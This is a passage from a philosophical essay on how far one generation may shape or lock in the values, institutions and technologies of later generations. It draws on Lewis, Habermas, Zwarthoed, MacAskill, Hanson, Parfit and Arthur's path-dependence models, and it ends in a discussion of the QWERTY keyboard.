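The just savings principle faces the same difficulty more directly, because it requires each generation to hand on a particular kind of society. Suppose that in 2150 most people in some country want a religious state in which everyone worships together. Liberal institutions would let them worship, found communities and try to convert their neighbours. But they could not make their neighbours join, so they could not have the life they want, which requires everybody to take part. The justification for these institutions is not fully neutral either, since it ranks each person's freedom to decide about religion above the value of a shared faith.

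However, handing on liberal institutions does not force anyone to keep them. A majority that inherits courts, newspapers and elections can vote to abolish them unless the constitution prevents it, while dissenters who inherit a theocracy may have no legal way to argue against it. If the living are unsure what their successors will want, this difference gives them a reason to leave liberal institutions, but it does not show that an eternity clause should protect those institutions from a majority.

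Liberals have to justify such a clause by appealing to personal autonomy, because the majority of 2150 would be deciding for its own dissenters and for children who may want to leave their parents' faith. Clark defends neutrality because individuals should be able to lead lives of their own design, and this reason applies to each of them. But a believer may think salvation matters more than such freedom, and Clark's argument gives her no reason, by her own standards, to accept the clause.

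## Shaping what later generations want

The weight that the majority's wish for a religious state in 2150 deserves may depend on how its members came to have it. Missionaries might have persuaded them, or their grandparents might have closed every secular school or chosen embryos for a tendency to believe. The believers could be equally sincere in all three cases. No generation can avoid influencing the next, so the difficulty is to say when influence becomes domination. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere in other people's choices without having to take account of their interests or opinions. On his view, a kind slave owner dominates his slaves even when he leaves them alone, because they depend on his goodwill.

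### C. S. Lewis and the master generation

In three 1943 lectures published as *The Abolition of Man*, the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that people who could design their descendants' values would rule them. He began with a school textbook that taught that calling a waterfall sublime only describes the speaker's feelings. Lewis thought that anyone who believed this about all values would come to treat pupils' values as something to manufacture.

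His first premise is that what people call man's power over nature is a power that some people hold over others, with nature as the instrument. An air passenger depends on the people who own or license aeroplanes, who can refuse to carry her, and people with bombers can attack her. Contraception gives the living a similar power over possible later people, whom they can prevent from existing or, through selective breeding, shape to suit their own preferences.

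Lewis then argues that each generation has power over its successors and limits the power of its predecessors by changing the environment it inherits and rebelling against tradition. Power therefore does not simply accumulate over the centuries. If people in the thirtieth century learned, through eugenics and scientific education, to make their descendants whatever they pleased, everyone born later would be weaker. Later generations might have better machines, but the people of the thirtieth century would have settled how they used them. Those people would probably also have thrown off tradition, and so escaped their ancestors' influence while controlling their descendants. Only a small minority could run such a programme, so Lewis expected "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

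Teachers have always tried to form their pupils, but Lewis saw two differences between earlier teachers and the new planners, whom he called the Conditioners. Earlier schemes, such as John Locke's proposal that children have leaky shoes, mostly failed because mothers, nurses and children ignored them. Earlier teachers also accepted the morality they taught. Lewis called this morality the Tao and found versions of it in Confucius, the Stoics and the Gospels. The Conditioners would decide what kind of conscience people should have, so they could not consult conscience about the decision.

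Lewis overstates his claim about power over nature, since a villager who learns to boil her drinking water gains power over disease without giving anyone power over her. But the claim does hold for the design of people. Even so, designed people would not necessarily be weaker. Parents who teach a child to read influence her greatly, and they leave her with more power, including the power to reject their beliefs. A generation might likewise design its descendants to reason more carefully or to resist addiction.

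Lewis therefore has to explain why the Conditioners would not use their power in this way. He argues that people who had stepped outside all traditional values could act only on their own impulses. The idea of goodness could not guide them, because they would be deciding what others would call good. Their choices would depend on heredity, digestion and the weather, and he doubts that such people would be kind.

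This is the weakest premise in the argument. A doctor who learns how evolution and upbringing gave her a horror of cruelty may still feel it, and knowing what caused a belief does not show that it is false. Lewis would answer that the Conditioners must also decide whether their descendants should have a sense of duty, and cannot appeal to duty in doing so. But people often use some of their values to assess others. Lewis himself accepts that traditional morality can develop from within, as a great poet changes a language by working in its spirit. People who knew how to design a conscience could work in the same way. Lewis shows at most that designers who rejected every value would have no guide, and he gives little reason to expect all designers to reject every value.

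Without this premise, Lewis cannot show that designed people would be less capable or less happy, but he can still argue that earlier people would dominate them. Even if the designers chose generously, later people would owe their ability to question anything to the goodwill of a few people in the thirtieth century, whom they could not consult or replace.

### Habermas on answering one's designer

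Lewis feared a powerful state, but defenders of liberal eugenics want the state to stay neutral and leave genetic choices to parents. They argue that parents may already hire tutors, send a child to special camps and give her growth hormone to add a few inches, so they should also be allowed to alter her genes for the same purposes. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas rejected this comparison in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003).

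Suppose two parents want their daughter to be a violinist. If they make her practise every day, she can protest at eight, ask them to justify themselves at sixteen, and decide at thirty which parts of her upbringing to accept as her own. Habermas thinks this later reckoning helps to restore the balance between parent and child. If they had instead altered her genes to give her musical talent, their wish would be part of her body. She could not answer it as she could answer the demand to practise, because her parents had settled the matter before there was anyone to talk to. She also could not revise it, which Habermas thinks would leave her only "fatalism and resentment".

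He also thinks she might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, because someone else shaped part of its beginning with a purpose in mind. He believes the practice would threaten moral equality too, because people who regard each other as equals do not think of one another as products. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because a doctor may presume that the future patient would consent. He concedes that the line between healing and enhancing is hard to draw in particular cases.

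Critics reply that children do not choose their upbringing either. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* points out that socialisation physically shapes an infant's brain, and denies that people can revise it more easily than a genetic enhancement. A woman whose parents spoke only Finnish to her can learn other languages, but she cannot change her mother tongue. New Humanist's *Getting better all the time* questions why people should lose their autonomy because they did not choose their enhanced nature, when nobody chooses an unenhanced one either.

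Habermas can answer that nobody decides the outcome of genetic chance, while a designed child is subject to another person's decision. This difference sometimes matters. A boy whose parents chose genes to make him short so that he would become a jockey has a complaint that a boy who is short by chance does not. But he would have the same complaint if they had left his genes alone and underfed him, and he would have none if they had altered a gene to spare him a painful disease. His parents wrong him by limiting his body to suit their own plan for his life, which they can do with or without genetic technology.

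Habermas thinks that learning her genes were designed could change how a person sees herself, whatever the genes actually did. Yet he also wonders whether people might get used to the idea and say "so what?" His argument does not assume that genes determine character, and Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, attributes that charge to a misreading.

The objection has to concern how the parents treated their daughter rather than how she feels about it. If the wrong lay only in her distress, they could avoid it by keeping the design secret or by designing a child who would not mind, but either would make their conduct worse.

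Whether the law should forbid such choices is a further question. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, explains why the objections of Lewis, the theologian Paul Ramsey and Habermas resonate with many people, but argues that they do not justify a ban on genetic enhancement. This conclusion is plausible when a few families make different choices, but less so if competition leads most parents to choose the same traits, because their children would then meet few people who had turned out differently. Habermas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who warned that the power of people living today would mean "the future bondage of the living to the dead".

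### Plastic trees and people who do not miss real ones

Earlier people can also change what later people want by taking things away. In the early 1970s, officials in Los Angeles County found that a strip of land beside a road had too little soil for trees. They put up artificial ones, but stopped after vandals tore some of them down. In 1973 the planning scholar Martin Krieger guessed in *Science* that there was "very little wrong" with plastic trees. He argued that society already conditions how people experience nature, so substitutes could give most of them the same feeling.

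Sagoff's *On Preserving the Natural Environment* called Krieger's proposal a "remarkable bit of advice". Like Barry, some critics reject the view that only satisfying preferences matters, and they take the proposal to show what is wrong with that view.

An adaptive preference is one formed by adjusting to what is available. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's indifference is poor evidence that he is no worse off without the grapes, because it comes from his failure to get them. Similarly, if one generation destroys the forests, its children may be content only because they have never known a forest, so their contentment is poor evidence that they have lost nothing.

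The fox once wanted the grapes, but the children never wanted forests, so one cannot ask whether their old desire would return if forests came back. One might ask whether they would still be content after learning what had existed and why it had gone, and some of them would be. People today know that mammoths existed, and few feel deprived without them. Everyone's preferences adapt to some extent, and a deaf person who builds a good life around sign language has not deceived herself. If a preference is adaptive, it therefore follows only that people's contentment does not show whether they have lost something important. Anyone who thinks they have lost something important must give a separate reason.

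In *Should Future Generations be Content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, Zwarthoed (2016) offers one based on autonomy. She imagines a world in which human beings are the only organisms. Machines stabilise the soil and absorb carbon, and factories make synthetic protein. People are as comfortable as the Western middle class is now, and they like their plastic trees. This world is emptier than Clark's Horrible World, which has lost its wild places and species but may still have gardens and farms.

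Zwarthoed relies on Raz's view that an autonomous person must have an adequate range of options. For Raz, the options must be varied enough for her to exercise all the capacities people have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, using their senses, imagining, feeling affection and thinking. Gyms, computer games and mathematics seem to provide for all of these. But Raz also holds that an autonomous person must be able to choose a life of self-realisation, in which she develops her capacities to the full. Zwarthoed infers that her options must allow this full development, and argues that contact with living nature may be necessary for it.

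She acknowledges that her evidence is mixed. In one experiment, students proofread better after spending time in a nature reserve than after spending it in a city or relaxing indoors, but an artificial garden might have the same effect, and the benefit might depend on already liking nature. She finds more promise in research on learning. Someone who gets lost on a mountain can usually tell which part was her own mistake and which part was the weather, while someone who fails to get a job often cannot. Plants and animals are also extremely varied, and they do not judge the people who study them. However, these studies come from a world that still has living nature, so they compare different amounts of contact with nature rather than some contact with none. She speculates that encountering complex things nobody designed is uniquely valuable.

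The argument also risks demanding too much. Sailing a square-rigged ship and ploughing with horses probably develop some abilities as nothing else does. If later people must be able to develop every capacity fully, the living might have to preserve these pursuits too. Zwarthoed's argument is stronger for preserving living nature as a whole than for preserving any single species, because losing nature would impair so many different abilities at once.

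She doubts that seed banks would be enough. Someone who has never seen a tree is less likely to spend money and effort planting one, so seeds do not give that person the same choice as a wood to walk in. People can therefore influence which options their successors will want just by deciding which options those successors will encounter.

### Four tests of influence

Zwarthoed distinguishes two ways of imposing a view of the good life: teaching it, and leaving people only the means to live by it. She argues that a generation can use only the second on people it will never meet. Genetic changes are an exception, because descendants can inherit them from people they never met. She also argues that the second way usually biases people without coercing them. Later people can, for example, turn a church into a library.

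Four questions help separate acceptable influence from domination. Does the influence give people reasons they can weigh? Can they resist it at the time? Can they reverse its effects later? Are those who exert it accountable to the people they influence? The table applies these questions to typical cases.

| Influence | Gives reasons? | Can be resisted? | Can be reversed? | Answers to the recipient? |
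|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Good schooling does, more so as pupils grow older | Partly, if pupils may question and argue | Beliefs usually can, early habits less easily | Partly, since pupils grow up and can vote on schools |
| Advertising | Seldom | Usually by adults, less by children | Usually, unless the product is addictive | Weakly, through sales and consumer law |
| Propaganda | It offers selected or false ones | Only if other sources are available | Often slowly | Rarely |
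| Genetic selection | No | No | Not by the person selected | Only afterwards, if the parents are alive |
| Direct design of preferences | No | No | Only if the design leaves a wish to reverse it | Only if the design leaves a wish to object |

Schooling varies widely on these counts. Canada's residential schools did badly on all four, although their staff also called their work education. Even good parents do badly at first, because a three-year-old can neither weigh their reasons nor refuse to learn their language. Ordinary upbringing is acceptable because it gradually gives the child the means to question it while the people responsible are still there to hear her. An influence that gives a small child no reasons and no way to resist is therefore easier to justify if she can later reverse it and hold someone accountable.

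A society can recover from propaganda even if many of the people who grew up with it never do. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied German opinion surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that people who had grown up under the Nazis were considerably more anti-Semitic than Germans born before or after them. Half a century of contrary teaching had not fully undone what they learned as children.

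Genetic choices also differ in whether later people can reverse them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. The twins cannot undo the edits and may pass them on, though their descendants might one day have them corrected. If a couple instead chooses one of several embryos, it is hard for the resulting child to claim that the choice harmed her, because she would not otherwise have existed (the non-identity problem). She can still object to her parents' reasons for choosing her.

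Nobody can yet design a person's preferences directly, though Shiller expects in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that people will be able to give artificially intelligent creatures whatever psychological traits they choose. Such a design could prevent every later complaint by removing the wish to complain. A designer might then cite the lack of complaints as evidence of consent, just as someone might cite people's contentment with plastic trees. The evidence would be worthless in both cases, but the designed person would be worse off, because someone who grew up among plastic trees can, if books about forests survive, still read them and change her mind.

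A designed trait would not necessarily amount to domination. If a generation made its descendants more curious, they could examine that choice and might decide to undo it. If it made them obedient, they probably would not. Kindness is harder to judge, because kind people would rarely want to become crueller, and the change might last for that reason alone. Children whose parents teach them to be kind rarely want to become crueller either, but their parents can give them reasons for kindness, and the children meet unkind people and can see what the alternative is like.

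## Whether the present may resist change in its successors' values

Few people would want to design their descendants' desires, but most hope that some of their own values will outlive them. Religious parents want their grandchildren to keep the faith, and democrats want theirs to keep holding free elections. They may leave laws, schools and endowments to make this more likely, and these will obstruct a later generation that sees things differently. Whether the earlier generation was entitled to create these obstacles depends partly on why the later one changed its mind.

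### Why values change

People sometimes change their values in response to reasons and experience. In the 1750s the Quaker preacher John Woolman travelled around the American colonies, asking fellow Quakers who owned slaves how they reconciled this with their religion. Many argued back, and some held out for decades. In 1776 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, which governed the Quakers of that region, decided to expel members who refused to free their slaves.

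Values also change through selection, when people who hold one set of values come to outnumber or overpower people who hold another. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill on how this happens. One society may conquer another, attract more immigrants, cope better with a new environment or have more children. North America has about 400,000 Amish, and their number has doubled roughly every twenty years. If that continued for two centuries, there would be about 410 million, more people than now live in the United States. Most Americans might then reject high school without anyone having argued them out of it. Chance can also change values, as when a custom dies out because the few families who kept it happened to move away.

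Values can also change through manipulation. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell describe a manual that the authorities issued to schoolteachers in Nazi Germany. Teachers had to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils while making clear that it applied only to racial comrades.

The cause of a change in values affects whether the change is evidence that the new values are better. Woolman's converts had faced arguments that their grandparents had never heard or had ignored. A slaveholding Quaker in 1700 who could have foreseen the decision of 1776 would therefore have had some reason to wonder whether she was wrong, but a forecast of Amish birth rates would not have given her one. MacAskill similarly writes that higher fertility or faster growth does not make a society morally superior, and that people improve their moral views mainly through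 reason, reflection and empathy.

It does not follow that the living may prevent change through selection. Amish parents wrong nobody by having seven children, and those children decide for themselves whether to join the church. MacAskill suggests international norms to stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one firm from dominating a market. Such norms could hardly work without restricting births or migration, so they would limit living people's choices about their own lives in order to preserve an earlier balance of values.

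Resisting manipulation is easier to justify, because manipulation bypasses the judgement that respect for later people is supposed to protect. The living can also resist it without deciding what their successors should believe, for instance by protecting independent newspapers and schools.

Real changes in values seldom have only one cause. Pennsylvania's Quakers depended less on slave labour than South Carolina's planters did, which probably made them easier to persuade that slavery was wrong. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. If he is right, a later generation's different values are weaker evidence that its ancestors were mistaken, though the later generation's arguments may still be good.

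### The argument from past moral error

In 1700 the main European colonial powers all permitted slavery in their colonies, and in 1800 hardly any country let women vote for its legislature. If either generation had made its values permanent, people today would still be living by them. Every earlier generation seems to have been badly wrong about something, and people alive now have no obvious reason to think they are the exception, so they should avoid making their own values permanent.

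This argument is strongest against preserving a whole outlook. Suppose a generation has twenty independent moral convictions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is only about 36 per cent, so a generation that made them all permanent would probably make at least one mistake permanent. If it made only one permanent, the risk would be 5 per cent. Real convictions are not independent and nobody knows the probabilities, but the risk of preserving an error still falls when a generation tries to preserve fewer of its convictions.

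The argument also presupposes that values can improve, since anyone who calls the values of 1700 mistaken is judging that some later values are better. But if values can improve, they can presumably get worse, and they have. Jews had equal civil rights throughout Germany by 1871, and the government took away their citizenship rights in 1935. Past changes in values therefore give people reason both to avoid preserving their mistakes and to protect what they have learned.

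Another argument against resisting change is that later people's lives are their own, so they should decide how to worship, marry and work, even if their ancestors had sounder opinions about it. This is a good reason to leave such matters to them. It does not cover a later majority that wants to take away its neighbours' right to vote, because that majority is deciding about its neighbours' lives as well as its own.

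### Wanting one's values to survive

People also have their own stake in what happens after they die. In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that a person who values something believes it valuable, has emotions about it that she thinks it merits, and treats facts about it as reasons to act. She will therefore almost always want it to last.

Scheffler asks his audience to imagine knowing that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects most people would be dismayed, and many would lose interest in projects such as curing cancer. Yet people now work cheerfully on such projects although they expect to die before the work succeeds. He concludes that in some respects the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

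Scheffler describes how people try to protect what they value after they die. They write wills and take part in traditions, which he defines as practices whose purpose is to preserve what people value beyond a single lifetime. Members of a tradition can think of themselves as custodians of values that will one day belong to their successors. They then feel more connected to the future, even though they will not live to see it.

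This is a plausible account of why the living care what later people value, but in the asteroid case there are no later people, which is a different loss from a change in their values. Suppose that humanity survives and that, a century from now, everyone stops caring about opera and enjoys other music. The cancer researcher's work would keep its point, because people would still want to recover from cancer, but an opera composer might feel that her work had lost some of its point. Her disappointment is reasonable, and it gives her a reason to write operas that people will want to hear and to teach young singers, but it does not entitle her to make anyone attend.

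Hilary Greaves, reviewing Scheffler's later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, objects that parts of his account describe what people already care about without showing why they should. That objection is more serious when the question is whose values should survive. A planter in 1850 could value the life of his plantation in every way Scheffler lists, grieve at the thought of its end and see reasons to defend it. Wanting to preserve a value therefore does not show that it deserves to be preserved. Roman Altshuler, in *The Significance of Future Generations*, reads Scheffler's argument as a blueprint for embracing a changing future. That reading fits the idea of a custodian, who looks after something others will take over, although Scheffler emphasises the hope that successors will share the values they receive.

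### Promises to the dead and to former selves

Some people think the dead have claims, and that later generations may wrong them by abandoning what they cared about. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) discusses a case that seems to support this. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he does ask, and tells her he releases her from her promise.

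Normally a person of sound mind can release someone from a promise made to him. A smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes cannot cancel the request by begging for one, but only because addiction clouds his judgement. The Russian, by contrast, has simply changed his mind. Parfit suggests that his wife may still think herself bound, because she made the promise to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists. She would then be like someone who promised a dying friend to help his children, with nobody left who could release her.

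In the 1984 version, which Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes, the young man asks his wife to regard the older one as his "corrupted later self". In 1973 Parfit had written only "later self". The extra word matters because much of the case's appeal comes from sympathy with the young man's ideals. Suppose a landowner in 1855 believes in serfdom and makes his wife promise never to let him free his serfs. By forty he has talked to them, read the arguments against serfdom and decided he was wrong. Her promise has the same form as the one in Parfit's case, but few people would think she ought to keep it.

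A constitution's founders are in a different position from Parfit's young Russian, who has his wife promise that the land he will inherit will be given away even if he changes his mind. Later judges, unlike the wife, made no promise to someone they loved, or to the founders at all. People born after the founding also never held the founders' ideals, so they cannot have betrayed them, whereas the husband once held the ideals he now rejects. If the older man is the same person as the younger, he can release his wife from her promise. If he is a different person, the younger man was giving away someone else's inheritance. Founders and their remote successors are certainly different people, so the founders are disposing of what will belong to others. Most people think that children are not bound by their parents' commitments, and Parfit himself suggests that we might come to think the same about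 our later selves.

The wife's best reason to refuse may be that the peasants would otherwise lose their land. This reason holds whether or not her husband is still the man she married. It also applies to generations, because a founder's rule may protect people whom a later majority would harm.

Any claims the dead have seem fairly weak. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to found a school for poor white orphan boys. The school excluded Black children until 1968, when it lost a long legal battle, and began admitting girls in 1984. His money still pays to educate poor children. A dead man's wishes give trustees good reason not to spend the endowment on themselves, but they hardly justify turning away a child because of his race.

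### Moral regress and cultural drift

Anyone who claims that some changes are corruptions must explain how a society's values get worse. Buchanan and Powell explain this for inclusiveness, the extension of moral concern to people outside one's own group. They call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it becomes widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which human beings evolved. In those conditions, groups competed fiercely, strangers could bring deadly diseases, and few institutions let people cooperate safely with outsiders. Trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant only missing a chance to cooperate. Evolution therefore favoured suspicion, and people still tend to judge a whole group of outsiders by one member's violence, but not by one member's kindness.

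Inclusive values can erode when such conditions return, or when enough people wrongly believe they have. Politicians can cause this by starting conflicts that destroy institutions and make people poor, or by persuading people that a minority threatens them. A false belief of this kind can become true, because people who think another group is hostile treat it badly, and its members respond in kind. Buchanan and Powell see evidence of progress even in propaganda that compares people to rats or cockroaches, because nobody would need to deny the victims' humanity if most people did not already think that human beings deserve moral consideration.

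On this account, the living can do a good deal to protect inclusive values without binding anyone. They can leave their successors peace, public health and trustworthy sources of information. People who are neither frightened nor deceived may still reject equality, but they will be better placed to judge it.

Hanson worries about how fast modern societies change their values. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, an interview, he calls culture humanity's superpower and argues that natural selection shapes it. Selection produces thriving cultures only if cultures vary enough, unsuccessful ones face enough pressure and each drifts relatively little. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a podcast, he complained that people now alter their most basic values with very little restraint. He thinks that the merging of the world's cultures has reduced variety and that wealth and peace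 have weakened selection, so nothing corrects harmful changes. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay based partly on an interview with him, summarises his forecast that today's dominant civilisation will decline and insular groups with many children will replace it.

The forecast is a long extrapolation. In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online discussion, one contributor doubts that the Amish and Mennonites would stay the same as they grew and thinks they might rediscover liberal values. Four hundred million people could not all live in small farming settlements, so some change seems certain. A deeper difficulty is that a culture may spread because it is good at conquest. Hanson can reply that a value does no good once nobody holds it, but this shows only that survival is necessary for a good culture,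 not sufficient.

Hanson also fears giving an authority the power to hold values steady. He argues that an organisation strong enough to limit competition between cultures would probably make the world's values converge faster than competition would. He suspects that many people want such limits because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* (2025) likewise warns against fixing values too early and recommends a society open to variation and competition.

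### The slaveholder and the democrat

Kentucky's constitution of 1850 made an owner's right to a slave, and to the slave's children, as inviolable as any other right of property. The legislature could not free slaves without their owners' consent unless it first paid the owners the slaves' full value. If a democracy adopted an unamendable clause in 2030 giving all its citizens equal rights, the clause would forbid voters in 2110 to take the vote away from a religious minority, even if seventy per cent of them wanted to. Both generations restrict their successors to preserve a value they hold dear, but most people today would condemn the Kentuckians and approve of the democrats.

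Certainty does not explain the difference. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good", and he seems to have been as sure of it as any democrat is of equality. His certainty deserved less weight because slaveholders had protected their views from criticism. Southern postmasters withheld abolitionist mail, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. But a planter who had read every abolitionist pamphlet and remained unconvinced would still have had no right to bind the children of the people he owned.

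The content of the clauses explains the difference, not the method, since both cases use a constitutional clause. Kentucky's clause kept people in bondage and gave them no say, while the democratic clause stops a majority from silencing some of its fellow citizens. As with the Corwin amendment, what matters is whose choices a rule protects. In a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan describes morality as centrally a matter of giving and taking reasons among equals, which tribalism rejects by treating outsiders as incapable of reasoning. On this view equal citizenship has a special status, because people need it to answer proposals that would harm them.

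This position is not neutral. Kim Sterelny (2019), in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress*, objects that Buchanan and Powell beg the question against moralities that base duties on particular relationships and do not extend them to everyone. A voter in 2110 who thinks he owes nothing to people outside his faith need not accept that they are entitled to an answer. Defenders of the clause have to say that he is wrong, and accept that they may be mistaken.

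Why the majority changed its mind matters less here than it would for a change in religion or taste. Suppose the seventy per cent formed their view after long public debate following a civil war with the minority. Their fears would deserve consideration and might justify disarming a militia, but the minority's claim to vote would be just as strong, because it depends on what its members would lose. By contrast, a nation's ancestors have no ground for preventing it from giving up its religion after reflection, though there is a reason to oppose a regime's lies if those caused the change.

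### Persuasion, institutions and irreversible control

Even a generation with good reason to resist a change may use the wrong means. Persuasion is the easiest to justify, because later people can read an argument and reject it, but it may achieve little. *Can we influence the values of our descendants*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers several studies that found no strong effect of the past on later values. One participant points out that the studies measure narrow traits. Another replies that this point is worth grappling with and offers Christmas as an obvious example of a custom that earlier generations passed on.

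Institutions are harder to ignore, although they still depend on people willing to use them. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids American states to deny anyone the vote because of race. In 1898 Louisiana adopted a new constitution with literacy and property tests designed to exclude Black voters, and the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. The amendment failed to protect two generations of Black Louisianans, but it remained law, and Congress relied on it to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965. An entrenched rule like this gives later reformers something to appeal to, but it doesn't guarantee that they will win.

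Irreversible control, such as designing descendants who could not want different values, would be dangerous because it would be so reliable. If Kentucky's planters had been able to breed a lasting approval of slavery into everyone, including the slaves, no later generation would have wished to abolish it. Anyone who takes past moral errors seriously has to allow that she may be making a similar one.

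The wish for such control can come from a reasonable fear. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should treat one another and when it is right to seek or share power, old questions that he expects powerful AI to raise in new ways. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) One essay discusses "deep atheism", his term for a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. Someone with this outlook does not expect the world to become good by itself or intelligence to make beings kind, and may therefore want extreme control over the future. Carlsmith notes that both the humans and the machines want such control in AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of the danger from AI.

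The same mistrust can extend to one's descendants. If intelligence does not make people good, the people of 2300 may be both cleverer and crueller than their ancestors. But coming first does not make the people of 2026 more trustworthy, so the mistrust that would lead them to control their successors is equally a reason not to give any one generation that power.

Carlsmith opens the series with a line from Abraham Lincoln's second inaugural address, asking for "firmness in the right, as God gives us to see the right". Lincoln spoke in March 1865, a few weeks after Congress sent the Thirteenth Amendment to the states. The amendment made slavery very hard to restore, but a later generation of Americans could still lawfully repeal the amendment.

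## How technologies and infrastructure become hard to replace

Article V of the US Constitution sets out the steps for repealing an amendment such as the Thirteenth, but there are no set steps for replacing a keyboard layout, a railway gauge or a power grid. People who want a different one have to build it, pay for it and persuade others to switch, and earlier users can make this very expensive without meaning to bind anyone. Economists explain this through path dependence, in which a later outcome depends on early events that could have gone otherwise.

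### A queue of buyers

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference between left and right. Each side becomes safer as more drivers use it. If one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road at the wrong moment, everyone else joins it. After that, a small reward for driving on the other side would not persuade anyone to switch.

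*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) sets out the full model. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each makes one permanent choice between two technologies, A and B. Suppose that when nobody has adopted either, type R buyers get 10 from A and 8 from B, and type S buyers get 8 from A and 10 from B. Each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to the value of the technology she chose, for instance because manufacturers learn from their mistakes. Each buyer is equally likely to be either type.

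If 7 people have bought A and 3 have bought B, an S buyer would get 8 + 3.5 = 11.5 from A and 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 from B, so she is indifferent. If one more person had bought A, she would get 12 from A and still 11.5 from B, so she would buy A even though she would prefer B if neither had any adopters. Her purchase widens the lead, which gives the next S buyer even more reason to buy A. Once either technology leads by more than 4 adopters, every later buyer chooses it.

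*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, treats technology A's lead over its rival as a random walk. The lead rises or falls by one with each buyer until one technology is so far ahead that every later buyer chooses it. The table gives A's chance of winning the market from each lead, assuming that indifferent buyers follow their own taste.

| A's lead over B | What an S buyer gains by choosing A | Chance that A takes the whole market |
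|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 50% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | −1 | 70% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 80% |
| 4 | 0 | 90% |
| 5 | +0.5 | 100% |

On average, one technology has won after 25 buyers, and the order in which buyers arrive can decide which one. If five R buyers come first and five S buyers follow, all ten choose A, but if the same ten arrive in the reverse order, all ten choose B.

A government that wants to reopen the choice has to act early. When A leads by 5, a subsidy of just over 0.5 is enough to win back the next S buyer. When A leads by 25, the subsidy has to exceed 10.5.

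Neither outcome is worse in this example, because the two technologies are equally good and tastes are evenly divided. In another of Arthur's examples, every buyer gets 10 from A and only 4 from B at the start, but B improves faster with adoption and would overtake A after thirty adoptions of each. Suppose each adopter adds 0.1 to A and 0.3 to B. The first buyer sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone after her. After a hundred purchases A is worth 20 to the next buyer, while B would have been worth 34 if the first hundred people had chosen it.

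The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that somebody who knew these figures could profit by preventing the mistake. A company that owned B could pay the first twenty buyers a total of about 63 to choose it. After that B would attract buyers without help, and by the hundredth it would be worth over 23 more than A, so the company could easily recover its money through higher prices. On their view, a bad technology wins only if someone knows that a better one exists and nobody can make money from that knowledge.

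This reply works best over short periods. A patent usually lasts twenty years, so a company cannot expect to recover its investment from buyers in 2126. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves note that one reason writers give for such failures is that some of the people affected are not yet born.

The model also assumes that each technology keeps improving as more people adopt it. Arthur points out that competing technologies may both survive if the gains level off, and that some technologies get worse with use. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites are used up, so it is unlikely to drive out every other source of electricity.

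### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In Christopher Latham Sholes's typewriter, the metal bars struck the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see them. If a bar jammed, the machine kept printing the same letter until she lifted the carriage to look. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. In 1873 the gunmaker Remington took over manufacture, and its mechanics put all the letters of TYPE WRITER in one row so that salesmen could tap out the brand name quickly.

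QWERTY was still far from secure when the 1880s began, as Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam, and one rival layout put ten letters that spell over 70 per cent of English words in its main row. David thinks touch typing made the difference, because its inventors adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard in the late 1880s. Employers then had reason to buy the machine that typists knew, and typists had reason to learn the layout that employers owned. Each new user made the system more useful to the others. Because typists could not easily retrain and manufacturers could cheaply rearrange their keys, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905.

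David concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". His evidence included wartime US Navy experiments with the keyboard layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. According to the experiments, faster typing would repay the cost of retraining a group of typists within ten days.

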